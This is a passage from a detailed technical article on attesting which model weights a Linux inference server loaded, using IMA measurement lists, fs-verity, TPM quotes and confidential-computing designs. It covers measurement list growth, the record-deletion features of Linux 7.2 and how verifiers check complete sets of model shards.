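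The kernel rejects a rule with an unknown template as an invalid argument. Copying the documentation's example into `/etc/ima/ima-policy` could therefore keep the machine from booting. The name `sigv3` is correct after `appraise_type=`, where it refers to the signature format. The documentation also splits its fs-verity examples over two lines with a backslash, but the kernel expects each rule on a single line.

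### Computing reference digests in advance

A publisher can compute fs-verity digests on any machine, whatever its filesystem, with the `fsverity` tool from the fsverity-utils package. It builds the tree in an ordinary program and doesn't change the file:

```
cd m70b
fsverity digest --hash-alg=sha256 --block-size=4096 *
```

The tool prints one line per file, with the digest and the name:

```
sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits> model-00017-of-00030.safetensors
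```

The verifier adds the prefix `verity:` to the digest and looks for the result in the measurement list. The publisher should state the hash algorithm and block size, and that no salt was used, because a server that uses different parameters will produce a different digest for the same file.

If the publisher provides only ordinary SHA-256 digests, an auditor can download the model, check every file with `sha256sum`, and then run the command above on the same copy. This requires one more pass over the 140 GB, and the verifier has to trust the auditor's result.

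On the server, the operator uses the same parameters to enable fs-verity on all 40 files, eight at a time:

```
find /srv/models/m70b -type f -print0 |
  xargs -0 -n 1 -P 8 fsverity enable --hash-alg=sha256 --block-size=4096
fsverity measure /srv/models/m70b/*
```

The last command prints the digests that the kernel now holds, which should equal the publisher's. `fsverity enable` fails with "Text file busy" if a download tool has the file open for writing. It's best to run `fsverity enable` before loading the new policy. The old ordinary rule makes IMA hash each file when `fsverity` opens it, but the new `appraise` rule blocks the open. For later updates, the download script should enable fs-verity and add the signature while the file still has its temporary name, then rename it, so that the server never opens an unprepared shard.

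## What happens to the measurement list when models are swapped often?

If a server switches back and forth between the same models, the list grows only the first time it loads each one, because IMA skips duplicate records. The list therefore doesn't show when the server returned to an earlier model. New versions, new adapters and new download paths add records, and before Linux 7.2 the kernel had no way to free the memory they use.

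### How the kernel suppresses duplicates

After hashing a file, IMA passes the finished record to `ima_add_template_entry()`. In the Linux 6.19 code by Hallyn and colleagues, the function works like this:

```
take the lock
unless the record is a violation:
    is its template digest already in the hash table, for the same PCR?
        yes: release the lock and return "hash_exists"
append the record to the list
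add its template digest to the hash table
extend the PCR
release the lock
```

The kernel keeps a hash table of the template digests it has recorded since boot. A template digest covers the file digest and the path, so the kernel drops a new record only if the file contents, path and PCR all match those of an earlier record. It doesn't extend the PCR for a dropped record, which avoids a slow TPM operation.

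The kernel does not check for duplicates before recording a violation, so the measurement list can contain several violations for the same file, within the limits that Linux 6.15 introduced.

| Event | New records |
|---|---|
| The server restarts with the same files | 0 |
| The server switches between two models it has loaded before | 0 |
| A new version replaces all 30 shards under the same names | 30 |
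| The operator downloads the same model to a new directory | 40 |
| The server loads a new adapter | 2 |
| A program changes a shard while the server is reading it | 1 violation, and 1 record for the new contents at the next open |

When booted with `integrity_audit=1`, the kernel writes a `hash_exists` message to the audit log for each record it drops. These messages can help an operator reconstruct what happened, but the TPM doesn't protect the audit log.

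### Loading A, then B, then A again

Suppose the server loads the 70-billion-parameter model at 9:00, switches to a smaller model at 11:00 and returns to the large one at 14:00. The measurement list contains 40 records for the large model, followed by the records for the small one. Reloading the large model adds no records and leaves the PCR unchanged, so a quote at 15:00 would have the same PCR value if the server were still running the small model. A verifier who assumes that the newest records belong to the model in use would identify the wrong model.

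Tushar Sugandhi of Microsoft described this problem in a commit message in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/security/integrity/ima/ima_queue.c, branch v6.12.94* (2021). If a measured value changes and then changes back, an attestation service wrongly concludes the middle value is current. The commit added the build option `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE`, which turns off the lookup so the kernel keeps duplicates.

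The option doesn't reliably solve the problem for models. If the large model's inodes are still in memory at 14:00 with their measured flags set, IMA doesn't hash the files again, so it adds no record. The option can also add records when nobody has swapped a model. On an ordinary FUSE mount, where IMA hashes a file at every open, eight workers that each open 30 shards add 240 records at every start. According to the commit message, evicting an inode can also lead to extra records. The operator also has to build a kernel with the option turned on.

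Loading the model from a new path works on any kernel. XFS can usually make a copy that shares its data with the original until one of them changes, so the copy takes little time or disk space:

```
cp -r --reflink=always /srv/models/m70b /srv/models/load-0412
```

When the server loads the model from `load-0412`, every file has a new inode, so IMA hashes it. Every file also has a new path, so its record isn't a duplicate. The list gains 40 records after the small model's, so the verifier can see the order of the loads. A hard link or a renamed directory doesn't add new records, because the inode keeps its measured flag.

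The operator needs a new directory name for every load. Each swap then requires a full hash, which takes about 70 seconds with one thread, and the measurement list grows every time.

### How fast the list grows

At 300 bytes per record, a swap that adds 40 records uses 12 kB of kernel memory. A thousand such swaps a day add 12 MB daily, or about 4.4 GB a year.

| What happens in a day | New records | Memory per day | Memory per year |
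|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 switches between known models at the same paths | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 new model versions, 40 files each | 800 | 240 kB | 88 MB |
| 1,000 new adapters, 2 files each | 2,000 | 600 kB | 219 MB |
| 1,000 swaps with 40 new records each | 40,000 | 12 MB | 4.4 GB |

A server could hardly reach the last row with the 140 GB model, because hashing 1,000 loads with one thread would take more than 19 hours. Smaller models or fs-verity make that rate possible. Most servers are probably closer to the second row, and 88 MB a year matters little on a machine with hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

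Adding a record also becomes slower when the list is very long. The hash table has 1,024 buckets, each holding a chain of digests, according to the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/security/integrity, branch v7.2-rc3* (2026). With 100,000 records, a chain has about 98 digests. After a year at 40,000 records a day, it has about 14,000, and the kernel compares a new digest with every digest in the chain while holding the lock.

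If the kernel runs out of memory for a new record, it logs an error and neither appends the record nor extends the PCR. The list still matches the PCR but has no record of the file.

### Sending and replaying a long list

A verifier that starts from the beginning of the list needs every record. In the binary format, each record for a shard takes 136 bytes, so 8,000 records come to 1.1 MB. At 40,000 records a day, a year's list comes to 2 GB.

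Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, timed the steps of an attestation on a desktop PC with about 8,000 records. Their system checks a player's machine before an online game starts. They averaged 50 runs:

| Step | First attestation | Repeat attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the list and build a hash tree over it | 12.20 s | 0.18 s |
| Get the quote from the TPM | 2.10 s | 2.10 s |
| Send the data and verify it on the server | 0.70 s | 0.70 s |
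| Total | 15.00 s | 2.98 s |

In the 12.20 seconds, the client program, written in Python, parses the list and builds its own Merkle tree with one leaf per record. IMA doesn't require this tree, so the figure doesn't measure an ordinary replay. The time works out to 1.5 milliseconds per record. If it grows in proportion to the list, a day's 40,000 records take about a minute.

An ordinary replay computes two short hashes per record, one for the template digest and one for the extend. For shard 17's record, the two SHA-256 hashes process 256 bytes, including padding. At 2 GB/s, hashing 8,000 records takes about a millisecond, and hashing a year's 14.6 million records takes about two seconds. Reading, sending and parsing the list, and looking up each digest in the approved list, should take much longer than hashing.

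The repeat attestation in the table is faster because the client keeps the leaves it has already computed. A verifier can similarly avoid repeated work by storing the last PCR value it verified and continuing from there, as the IMA documentation recommends. If the server has loaded one new model since then, the verifier needs only 40 records, less than 6 KB.

### Why the kernel couldn't simply delete old records

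A new verifier has to replay the list from the start. If the kernel threw away old records, only a verifier that had stored a later PCR value could still check the machine.

Microsoft developers had been asking for a way to free the memory since at least 2023. *IMA Log Snapshotting Design Proposal* (Shringarputale, 2023) gives the example of a policy that measures proc, sysfs and debugfs on a long-running device. The maintainers considered several designs and, according to Zohar's pull request for Linux 7.2, rejected some because of filesystem constraints, locking, or the need for a new critical data record.

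Linux 7.2 has two ways to remove records, and both rely on a program outside the kernel to save those records. The two methods require the build option `CONFIG_IMA_STAGING`, which is off by default so that a machine doesn't delete records that no program has saved.

### Staging everything and confirming the deletion

The option adds a second set of list files whose names end in `_staged`. A program with the privilege `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` writes `A` to one of them to stage the whole list, reads the records from it, and writes `D` to delete them. With a shell, this could look as follows:

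```
cd /sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima
exec 3<> binary_runtime_measurements_staged
echo A >&3 &&
  cat <&3 > /var/lib/ima/part-0001.bin &&
  sync /var/lib/ima/part-0001.bin &&
  echo D >&3
exec 3>&-
```

Suppose the list has 6,052 records. After `A`, all 6,052 are in the staged list and the ordinary list is empty. If the server loads an adapter at that moment, its two records go into the ordinary list. After `D`, the staged list is empty and the ordinary list still has those two.

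The script keeps the file open throughout because the kernel allows either several readers or one writer at a time. If a program closed the file between `A` and `D`, another could open it and delete the staged records first. Roberto Sassu, who wrote the feature, moved the `A` command from the ordinary list file to the `_staged` file during patch review for this reason.

If a program crashes after writing `A`, the records stay in the staged list. With the patch *Add support for staging measurements with prompt* (Sassu, 2026), a second `A` then fails with "File exists". The restarted program should read the staged records, compare them with the last file it saved, and write `D`. If the program saved the same records twice, replaying them fails until it removes the extra copy.

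Staging affects commands that read the ordinary list. After `D`, that list no longer begins with `boot_aggregate`, and a search for `/srv/models/m70b/` may find nothing even though the saved file has all 40 records. An operator looking for the latest policy record has to search the saved files as well as the ordinary list.

### Deleting the first N records

The other method works on the ordinary list file. A program reads the list, decides how many records to remove, and writes that number:

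```
exec 3<> binary_runtime_measurements
cat <&3 > /var/lib/ima/current.bin
# replay current.bin against the quote to find N, here 6040
echo 6040 >&3
exec 3>&-
```

The kernel removes the 6,040 oldest records without waiting for confirmation, so the program must save them first. The Linux kernel documentation warns about two programs that independently calculate N from the same list. If both write 6,040, the kernel deletes 12,080 records, half of which neither program has saved. A program can prevent this by keeping the file open for writing from when it reads the list until the kernel deletes the records.

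### When the list is longer than the quote

The list can contain more records than the quote covers, especially while a server is loading a model and opens 40 files in a short time. The agent, the program that answers the verifier's requests, has to handle the extra records. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, used to fail when a machine opened many measured files in quick succession because, according to Red Hat, its verifier processed additions to the list incorrectly. Red Hat closed the bug in May 2023.

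Suppose the quote covers 6,040 records and the server has opened 12 more files by the time the agent reads the list. The two methods handle the 12 extra records differently:

- With `A` and `D`, the agent saves all 6,052 records and deletes them from the kernel. It replays the saved copy until the result matches the quote, sends the first 6,040, and keeps the other 12 for the next request.
- With N, the agent replays the list in the same way, sends the first 6,040 and deletes only those. The other 12 stay in the kernel's list.

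In both cases, the agent has to get the quote before it reads the list. If it stages the list first, the quote may cover records added after staging, and the replay won't produce the signed value until the agent also reads those records.

### How much memory a deletion frees

By default, `D` frees only part of each record. The kernel keeps the template digests so that it can still detect duplicates of deleted records. According to the Linux kernel commit messages, this reduces the saving when there are many records.

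For shard 17, the structures in the source code add up roughly as follows on a 64-bit machine that stores a SHA-1 and a SHA-256 template digest for each record:

| Part of the record | Bytes | After a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| File digest and path | 90 | Freed |
| Two template digests | 132 | Kept |
| Structures for the list and the hash table | 104 | Kept |
| Total | 326 | 90 freed, 236 kept |

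Staging with the default deletion therefore frees only about 28% of the memory. At 40,000 records a day, 3.4 GB would still build up in a year. The exact numbers depend on the path's length and on how the kernel rounds up small allocations.

With the boot option `ima_flush_htable`, `D` replaces the hash table with an empty one, which frees the complete records. The kernel then no longer recognises duplicates of records from before the deletion. If IMA hashes the large model again after a `D`, the list gains another 40 records for it. Some returns to an old model therefore show up in the list, provided the kernel has discarded the measured flags in the meantime, for example because the operator unmounted the volume.

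`ima_flush_htable` works only with `A` and `D`, because flushing the table after deleting only the first N records would require the kernel to remove N digests one by one while holding the lock that new measurements need. A kernel with `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE` keeps no digests for lookup, so a deletion frees the whole record even without `ima_flush_htable`.

### Why Linux has both methods

Sassu, of Huawei, wanted to move the whole list out of the kernel. Gregory Lumen and Steven Chen of Microsoft wanted a simpler operation that trims the list after a verifier has checked it. In December 2025, Lumen argued that staging was unnecessarily complex because a program outside the kernel could get the same result by trimming alone. Lumen also pointed out that a kexec between staging and saving could lose records.

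Sassu answered by comparing the locking step by step. Staging needs the lock only to swap two pointers, after which a program can read and delete the old list without delaying new measurements. As he understood the proposal, trimming walks through the list twice under the lock, once to read it and once to delete the first part. Zohar similarly said that trimming without staging holds the lock for a time that depends on the size of the list.

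Sassu removed that objection in the spring of 2026 by changing the code for deleting N records, as Chen had suggested. With the change, the kernel finds the cutting point without the lock, takes the lock only to make the cut, and frees the memory afterwards. In the thread on Sassu's *Introduce staging mechanism*, Chen then argued that Linux should have only this method, because it needed nearly half as much code and programs would not have to combine a staged list with a current one.

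Lakshmi Ramasubramanian, also of Microsoft, described how an agent would use it. The agent opens the list for writing, sends the records and the quote to the verifier, and deletes the records only after the verifier answers. The kernel keeps its copy until the verifier has checked it. But no other program can open the list while the agent waits, so a slow verifier holds up every other agent on the machine.

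Zohar was not convinced, and suspected that only an agent that isn't saving the records needs to remove exactly those covered by a quote. Zohar called the method "a concession for your environment" and said it was not the recommended solution. Sassu was happy to support both methods. The kernel gained both in June 2026, and the commit for deleting N records names Chen as co-developer.

The final versions differ little in locking. Zohar's suspicion doesn't hold for every user, since an agent can save the whole list and still delete only the verified part. `A` and `D` have a practical advantage on a server whose list grows quickly because they work with `ima_flush_htable`. Deleting N records suits an operator who has a single verifier and wants the kernel to keep each record until that verifier accepts it.

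### What kexec does to the list

The PCR keeps its value when a new kernel starts through kexec. For this reason, a kernel built with `CONFIG_IMA_KEXEC` passes the old records to the new one, so the list doesn't get shorter. Without that option, the new kernel starts with an empty list that doesn't match the PCR.

In the 6.19 code, the new kernel doesn't enter the old records in its hash table, so IMA adds records for the same files a second time when programs open them again. If a normal boot produces 5,000 records, each kexec adds about 1.5 MB plus 12 kB for the model. The list therefore grows each time an operator uses kexec for a quick kernel update.

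Lumen's concern about lost records led to a change in the staging patches. Sassu first replied that programs should coordinate staging with kexec themselves. Later that day, in Sassu (2025), *Add support for staging measurements for deletion*, he offered to have the kernel carry the staged records over. Linux 7.2 copies any staged records ahead of the current ones.

If a program writes `D` after the kernel has stopped taking measurements for the restart, the write fails with `ESTALE`, which means that the new kernel will receive the records it tried to delete. The program should discard its own copy of them to avoid duplicates. Records that the program deleted earlier exist only in its saved files, so those files have to survive the kexec.

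### Keeping the saved records

After a deletion, the saved files are part of the evidence. The Linux kernel documentation advises an agent to keep all of them, even if its usual verifier has already checked them, because a different verifier may need the list from the start. For example, if a server's last hardware restart was in March, an auditor who begins checking it in October needs all the records since that restart.

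If the operator loses one of the saved files, no new verifier can complete the replay until the next hardware restart. An intruder with root access can cause the same failure by deleting records before anyone saves them. But the intruder can't hide a wrong shard this way, because the failed replay alerts the verifier. Copying each file to another machine right after saving it protects against both accidents and intruders.

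The files need a fixed order, and the operator should start a new series after every hardware restart but not after a kexec. At 40,000 records a day, a year's files take up about 2 GB of disk.

### Support in distributions and agents

No major distribution appears to have turned on `CONFIG_IMA_STAGING` by late 2026, and Keylime does not appear to support staging. Linux 7.2 is only a few months old. Zohar described the option as a safeguard until environments are ready to preserve the records.

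The IMA documentation's *IMA Configuration* lists Fedora, RHEL, Ubuntu, Debian and several other distributions that include IMA itself. To find out whether a particular kernel supports staging, an operator can check its build options:

```
grep CONFIG_IMA_STAGING /boot/config-$(uname -r)
```

An operator shouldn't use staging with an agent that doesn't support it. Such an agent reads only the kernel's current list, and a new verifier can't replay that list from the boot value. An agent that tracks its position by counting records from the start of the file also loses that position. TPM-Attest can be set to reject any list with fewer than 500 records, so it might reject a machine right after a deletion.

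For now, the operator has to write or adapt a program that saves and joins the records. Stefan Berger of IBM successfully tested `A` and `D` with his own FUSE-based program, which copies the list out of the kernel. Such a program could present the saved and current records as one file, so existing agents would not need to change.

### Ways to keep the list short

Keeping each model at a stable path does the most to limit the list's growth. Suppose a server switches among 20 models, each with 40 files, a thousand times a day. If each model has a fixed directory, the list gains 20 × 40 = 800 records in total, however long the server runs. If a script downloads the model into a new temporary directory for every swap, the list gains 40,000 records a day. In containers, the operator should mount the models at the same path every time. Hugging Face's cache also helps, because revisions of a model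 that share a file use a single stored copy, which normally needs only one record.

When models are swapped at the same path, the measurement list doesn't show a return to an earlier model. Using a new path for each swap records these returns but makes the list longer. An operator who needs the order of the loads as evidence has to accept that growth.

Storing a model in fewer, larger files reduces its number of records. Merging the 30 shards into one file cuts the 40 records to 11, and a GGUF file that also contains the tokenizer and the template can cut them to 1. But a merged file can't be hashed in parallel and needs a new digest in the approved list, so merging isn't worthwhile for a model that rarely changes.

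Narrower rules can matter more to the list's size than the models do. In the earlier example of a broad read rule, the 20 status files add 28,800 records a day, the same number as 720 model swaps. openSUSE's *Notes about the IMA policy* describes an example Keylime policy that starts from `tcb` and filters out parts of the system by SELinux file type. On a model server, group H of the policy, the rule for container overlays, is the most likely source of unwanted records.

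Renaming each shard into place only after it has fully downloaded also helps. If the server opens an unfinished shard, the list can gain three records instead of one.

Hardware restarts also limit the list. With a restart every 30 days, even the server that adds 12 MB a day never holds more than about 360 MB of records, plus those from booting. After each restart, IMA has to hash every model in full at its next load, and the verifier has to start again from the new boot. Many operators restart at least that often for security updates, so they don't need staging to control memory use.

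## What can a verifier conclude about the model being served?

A verifier can conclude that some program on the machine opened files with the approved digests at least once since the last hardware restart, provided the kernel is intact and the policy covered those files. IMA's records alone don't show that the weights in those files produced a particular answer. To establish that, the verifier also needs to know what the server's code does, whether the operator can interfere with its memory, and whether the attested machine is the one that answers requests.

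### Checking the evidence step by step

Suppose a customer's verifier sends the server a fresh random number. The server returns a quote over PCRs 0 to 10 from the SHA-256 bank, the values of PCRs 0 to 9, and a measurement list of 6,300 records. The verifier then takes these steps:

1. It checks the quote's signature, the certificate of the signing key and the random number.
2. It replays the list until the result matches the quote, and rejects the evidence if no record produces a match.
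3. It compares PCRs 0 to 9 with known good values, recomputes `boot_aggregate`, and confirms that the policy in force covered the model volume.
4. It looks for violations and zero digests among the model's records, and rejects the machine if it finds any.
5. It matches the 30 shards and the ten small files to their reference values.

A TPM 2.0 quote contains a single digest over all the selected registers instead of their values. The verifier therefore tests a candidate for PCR 10 after every record:

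```
pcr10 = 32 zero bytes
for each record, from the first:
    d = SHA256(template data), or 32 bytes of 0xff for a violation
    pcr10 = SHA256(pcr10 || d)
    if SHA256(PCR0 || ... || PCR9 || pcr10) == digest in the quote:
        stop; the quote covers the records up to this one
```

A match also confirms the values that the server sent for PCRs 0 to 9. According to the IMA documentation, sending a separate reading of PCR 10 has no advantage, because the register can change between the reading and the quote. An agent that repeats the reading and the quote until they agree may time out while IMA is measuring many files, as it does when a model loads.

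A violation identifies the file only by its path, and a file can have a different path inside a container. The verifier should therefore reject any violation under `/srv/models/m70b/` and any other it can't attribute to a harmless file such as a log. After a rejection, the machine can't pass verification again until the operator restarts it.

### Recognising a complete set of shards

If eight threads load the model, the order of the shard records changes from one start to the next, and records from other programs appear between them. Thirty shards can appear in about 2.7 × 10³² different orders, each of which gives PCR 10 a different final value. No publisher can provide a reference value for PCR 10, so the verifier uses the register only to check the list, and then compares the files as a set:

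```
approved = {file name: digest}, 40 entries
seen = empty set
for each covered record under /srv/models/m70b/:
    name = last part of the path
    if name not in approved or digest != approved[name]:  reject
    add name to seen
if seen lacks any of the 40 names:  reject
```

The last line rejects a server that streams its weights over the network, because such a server leaves no shard records. It also rejects a legitimate server if the approved list includes a file the server never opens, such as `README.md`. Starting the server once on a clean machine shows which files the list should require.

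Checking names as well as digests matters when one approved file could be swapped for another. For example, a publisher may have released two chat templates, one with a safety instruction and one without, and both digests are genuine. Hugging Face's cache stores files under hashes instead of their original names, so if the server loads from it, the verifier has to look up the digest alone and use the index and configuration to tell which files belong together.

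### How Keylime and Intel Trust Authority check the list

Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* describes a policy that maps each path to one or more accepted digests. Keylime can build such a policy from a plain list with a digest and a file name on each line, which is what `sha256sum` prints:

```
sha256sum /srv/models/m70b/* > allowlist.txt
keylime-policy create runtime --allowlist allowlist.txt
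```

The operator should run the first command on a trusted copy of the model, at the same path as on the server. Keylime can also generate a policy from a running machine's measurement list, but that policy would approve an altered shard if the server had already loaded one. The complete policy also needs the operating system's files and `boot_aggregate`.

Keylime requests quotes repeatedly and marks the machine as failed if a record's digest doesn't match or its path isn't in the policy. In the documentation's example, an unknown script run by root produces the message "File not found in allowlist", and Keylime stops polling the machine. The policy can exclude paths by pattern, which an intruder could exploit by placing weights under an excluded path.

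Keylime's documentation describes failures for unexpected files but not for missing ones, so an operator who uses Keylime for models should add a separate check that all 40 records are present. The sample IMA policy also needs changing, because it measures programs, libraries and kernel modules but has no rule for files that a program only reads, and it excludes tmpfs and overlays. With that policy, Keylime could report a machine as healthy even if IMA had measured none of the shards.

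Intel Trust Authority, an attestation service, also replays the list and then applies rules that the customer writes. The sample rule in Intel's *Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)* (2024) collects all digests recorded for one path, requires at least one, and compares only the latest with the expected value. The rule therefore detects a missing file but allows a version that the operator has since replaced.

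But the latest record doesn't always describe the latest load, because the kernel drops duplicates. Suppose an intruder controls what is at shard 17's path:

1. The server loads an altered shard, and IMA records its digest.
2. The intruder puts the genuine shard in place, the server restarts, and IMA records the approved digest.
3. The intruder puts the altered shard back and restarts the server. IMA drops the new record because it duplicates the first one.

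Intel's sample rule accepts this machine because the latest digest is the approved one. Keylime rejects it at the first record. A verifier for models must check both that every record at a model path has an approved digest and that every required file appears.

This strict check makes updates harder. If an operator replaces version 1 of the model with version 2 at the same path, the list contains both sets of digests until the next hardware restart. If the verifier accepts both, it can't detect a return to version 1. The operator can avoid the ambiguity by restarting the machine after the update.

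### Published digests or signatures

For its reference values, the verifier can use either digests it obtained in advance or a signature included in the record. With `template=ima-sig`, IMA copies the signature from the file's `security.ima` metadata into a third field of the record. A `measure` rule doesn't make the kernel check the signature, so the verifier has to check it with the publisher's public key.

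A verifier that checks signatures needs only one key for all of a publisher's files, including future releases. But a signature only shows who approved a file. If the publisher signs its 70-billion-parameter model and a smaller, cheaper model with the same key, an operator can serve the smaller one to a customer who ordered the larger one and still pass every signature check. Keylime warns that signatures, unlike file hashes, don't protect against renaming files or replacing them and their signatures with other versions. Using a separate key for each model version would solve this, but the publisher would then have to distribute as many keys as it would digest lists.

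According to the IMA documentation, a verifier that has a list of approved digests doesn't need signatures, and comparing digests is also faster. A digest list is the better choice for a customer or auditor who cares about one particular model. Signatures suit the operating system and server packages, which change often and number in the thousands.

Signatures also enlarge the list. A 2,048-bit RSA signature takes 256 bytes and its header takes 9, so shard 17's record grows from 136 to 406 bytes.

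Until 2026, a signature on an ordinary file covered the file's digest directly. Linux 7.1 extended version 3 signatures, previously available only for fs-verity, to ordinary files. According to an April 2026 Linux kernel commit, `appraise_type=imasig` accepts versions 2 and 3, while `appraise_type=sigv3` requires version 3.

A version 3 signature covers a structure that combines the digest with its type and algorithm, so a verifier has to rebuild that structure to check the signature. The signature table in the IMA documentation lists version 3 only for fs-verity, so software that follows it may treat an ordinary file's digest as the wrong type. The 7.1 kernel code also failed to read the hash algorithm from version 3 signatures on ordinary files, so it could compute the wrong kind of digest if a file's signature used SHA-512 on a machine with SHA-256 as its default. The fix is in Zohar's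 list of changes for Linux 7.2.

Linux 7.2 also added ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, but only for version 3 signatures. A quantum computer able to break RSA could forge the publisher's RSA signatures, but building a different shard with the same SHA-256 digest would still be impractical. Publishers who rely on digest lists still have to deliver them securely, and may want to sign them with ML-DSA.

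The drawback is that these signatures make the measurement list larger. An ML-DSA-65 signature, the middle of the three standard sizes, takes 3,309 bytes, which brings shard 17's record to about 3.5 KB and all 40 records to about 140 KB. This is negligible for one model, but a Python server with 5,000 signed files would add about 17 MB to the list.

### From an opened file to an answer

Even if all checks succeed, the verifier still needs several premises to conclude that the approved model answered a customer's request, and IMA supports only some of them.

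This argument assumes that the kernel and the TPM are intact. Measured boot, which Keylime's *Attestation Security* also relies on, identifies the kernel that started, but an intruder may have since exploited a bug in it to record false digests. The verifier can reduce this risk by rejecting unapproved kernel modules and kernels with known flaws.

With a virtual TPM, the result also depends on the integrity of the host, as Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* warns. A customer who distrusts the operator therefore gains little from a virtual TPM on the operator's host. Intel's example avoids this problem by placing the virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor isolates from the host. Intel's sample policy checks both that machine's measurement and the IMA records.

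If the kernel is intact, IMA's records are direct evidence that a program opened the files, but weaker evidence that the program was the inference server. Under a rule that covers the volume, a backup or checksum tool can produce the same 40 records. If the list has records of every program and only the server has a reason to read weights, the server is the likely reader. A rule with `uid=990` ties the record to the server's account, though any other program running under that account also matches.

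The server's code and settings determine whether it computed its answers with the measured weights. If the code matches approved digests, the verifier can find out what that code is able to do. But the measurement list doesn't show which of two approved models is in use, or whether options such as conversion to 8 bits are set.

IMA provides no evidence about the weights once they are in GPU memory. The verifier can be confident that the GPU still holds the approved weights only if the server has no function for replacing them and the hardware stops the operator from changing the GPU's memory.

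Even perfect evidence about one machine doesn't show which machine answered a prompt. An operator could keep one server running the expected model for attestation and forward customers' prompts to another machine with a cheaper model. The verifier can rule this out only if the quote includes the public key of the encrypted connection and the private key never leaves the attested server. On an ordinary server, the operator can use root access to copy the private key from memory.

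### A server that hashes its own weights

Approved server code can fill these gaps by reporting what it loaded. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) sketches this for an open-source inference server in a confidential virtual machine. The machine's launch measurement and the IMA list identify the server's code. The server computes a digest of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the signed evidence. The verifier trusts the digest because it can inspect the server's source code.

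Having the program that loads the weights also hash them shows which program read them, and it works for weights that arrive over the network too. The program has to hash the same buffers that it passes to the GPU, because if it hashes a file and then reopens it, the contents could have changed. Imamura suggests several places for the digest. The hardware report's field for a program's own data is easier to use than the IMA list, because only kernel code can add such data to the list.

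Imamura mainly addresses models whose weights are secret. A digest means little to a verifier who can't obtain the file, so a separate auditing program tests the weights in a confidential virtual machine with a suitable GPU. It then issues a certificate that links the weights' digest to a result, such as a score for resisting prompt injection. A developer could run many audits and present only the best one, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify the audit settings they require.

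Imamura built a prototype that checks Python scripts but did not build one for model weights or report how long they take to hash. Hashing the 140 GB model this way should take about as long as it does under IMA. An operator who adopts this design can drop the `measure` rule for the shards to avoid hashing them twice.

### A loader that uses the bytes it checked

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a service that ensures the data it checks is the data it uses. TDX is Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The loader reads the base model, tokenizer, configuration and adapter into protected memory, checks their digests, and passes the same buffers to the inference software without reopening the files.

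The service also ties the evidence to the TLS connection by hashing the client's random number with the connection's public key and other session data, and placing the result in the hardware quote. The private key stays in protected memory. The client checks the quote on its own connection before sending a prompt, and the adapter's owner does the same before sending a decryption key.

In tests, the receiver rejected packages with a wrong identifier, digest, key or size for each model. The verifiers also refused a machine after an automatic update changed three boot loader entries, as intended. An operator therefore has to coordinate every such update with everyone who verifies the machine.

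Li and colleagues compared requests from outside the cloud with the same inference running directly in the virtual machine. On the larger machine, the protected service added 0.231 to 0.270 seconds per request on average. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the average rose from 10.803 to 11.066 seconds. Over 12 boots of a smaller machine with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, requests took 6.3% longer. These figures include the network and the whole service, so they don't isolate the time added by the loader.

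Running on the CPU causes the larger slowdown. In a separate test with the 8-billion-parameter model, the protected CPU generated 1.98 tokens per second, while an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode generated 72.45. The 140 GB model would be far too slow for conversation on such a CPU. If the model runs on a GPU, the verifier also has to check the GPU's attestation and its link to the virtual machine.

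### Evidence for each answer

The PAL\*M system (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) covers the GPU and produces evidence about individual answers. It hashes the model, tokenizer, prompt and response inside a TDX machine and combines these digests with the GPU's attestation in one quote. A customer can hash the answer they receive and compare the result with the quote, so an answer from a different server doesn't match.

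They measured the total time on an NVIDIA H100, first for a single prompt and then for a session of 50 prompts:

| Model | One prompt, without and with evidence | 50 prompts, without and with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s, 43.31 s | 227.02 s, 256.19 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.09 s, 40.55 s | 471.22 s, 489.69 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.40 s, 29.94 s | 232.70 s, 249.37 s |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report that the overhead for Llama is 66% of the total time in one case and 11% in the other, which are increases of 198% and 13% over the time without evidence. The added time is about 29 seconds in both cases because most of it is spent hashing the 15 GB model once. Creating the quote and the GPU's attestation takes less than a second.

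The Python prototype hashed the model at about 0.55 GB/s. At that rate, hashing the 140 GB model would take more than four minutes, though faster code could shorten this. The design also assumes that the weights fit into the GPU's memory, which was 94 GB in the tests, so the operator would have to compress the 140 GB model or extend the system to several GPUs.

For training data, which programs often read in random order, PAL\*M uses a hash that doesn't depend on the order. It turns each item and its position into a large number and multiplies the numbers modulo a 2,048-bit prime. Applied to the digests `d1` to `d30` of the shards, this would give

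```
M = h(d1 || 1) × h(d2 || 2) × ... × h(d30 || 30)  mod q
```

A server that loads shards in parallel could report `M` as a single value for the whole model. PAL\*M takes about 2.4 milliseconds per item, so 30 shards would take under 0.1 seconds once their digests are known. A verifier that already has the IMA list doesn't need `M`, because it can compare the digests as a set.

### An image fixed at launch

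The operator can also put the server and the model on a read-only disk image protected by dm-verity, which builds a hash tree over a whole disk device. The root hash goes into the kernel's command line or the initial boot image, and measured boot can cover both. The verifier then compares one value instead of 40 records, and the kernel checks each block as it is read from the disk.

A dm-verity image of model weights should need about as much storage and hashing as fs-verity, though none of the three papers timed one. In a related arrangement, Li and colleagues put their server program and its libraries in a read-only filesystem inside the measured boot image.

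A fixed image rules out unnoticed changes to the disk, but every new model or adapter needs a new image, a new reference value and usually a restart. A fixed image also doesn't show that the server used the weights on it, because the server could still download others unless its approved code cannot.

The first three approaches in the table depend on approved server code and on hardware that prevents the operator from accessing its memory. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail that extracted signing keys from such hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000, so an operator with physical access may still be able to forge the evidence.

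| Premise | Server hashes its own weights | Loader uses the checked bytes | PAL\*M | dm-verity image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server read these weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only that the image contains them |
| It used the bytes behind the digest | If it hashes the buffers it uses | Yes | Yes | Only for data it reads from the image |
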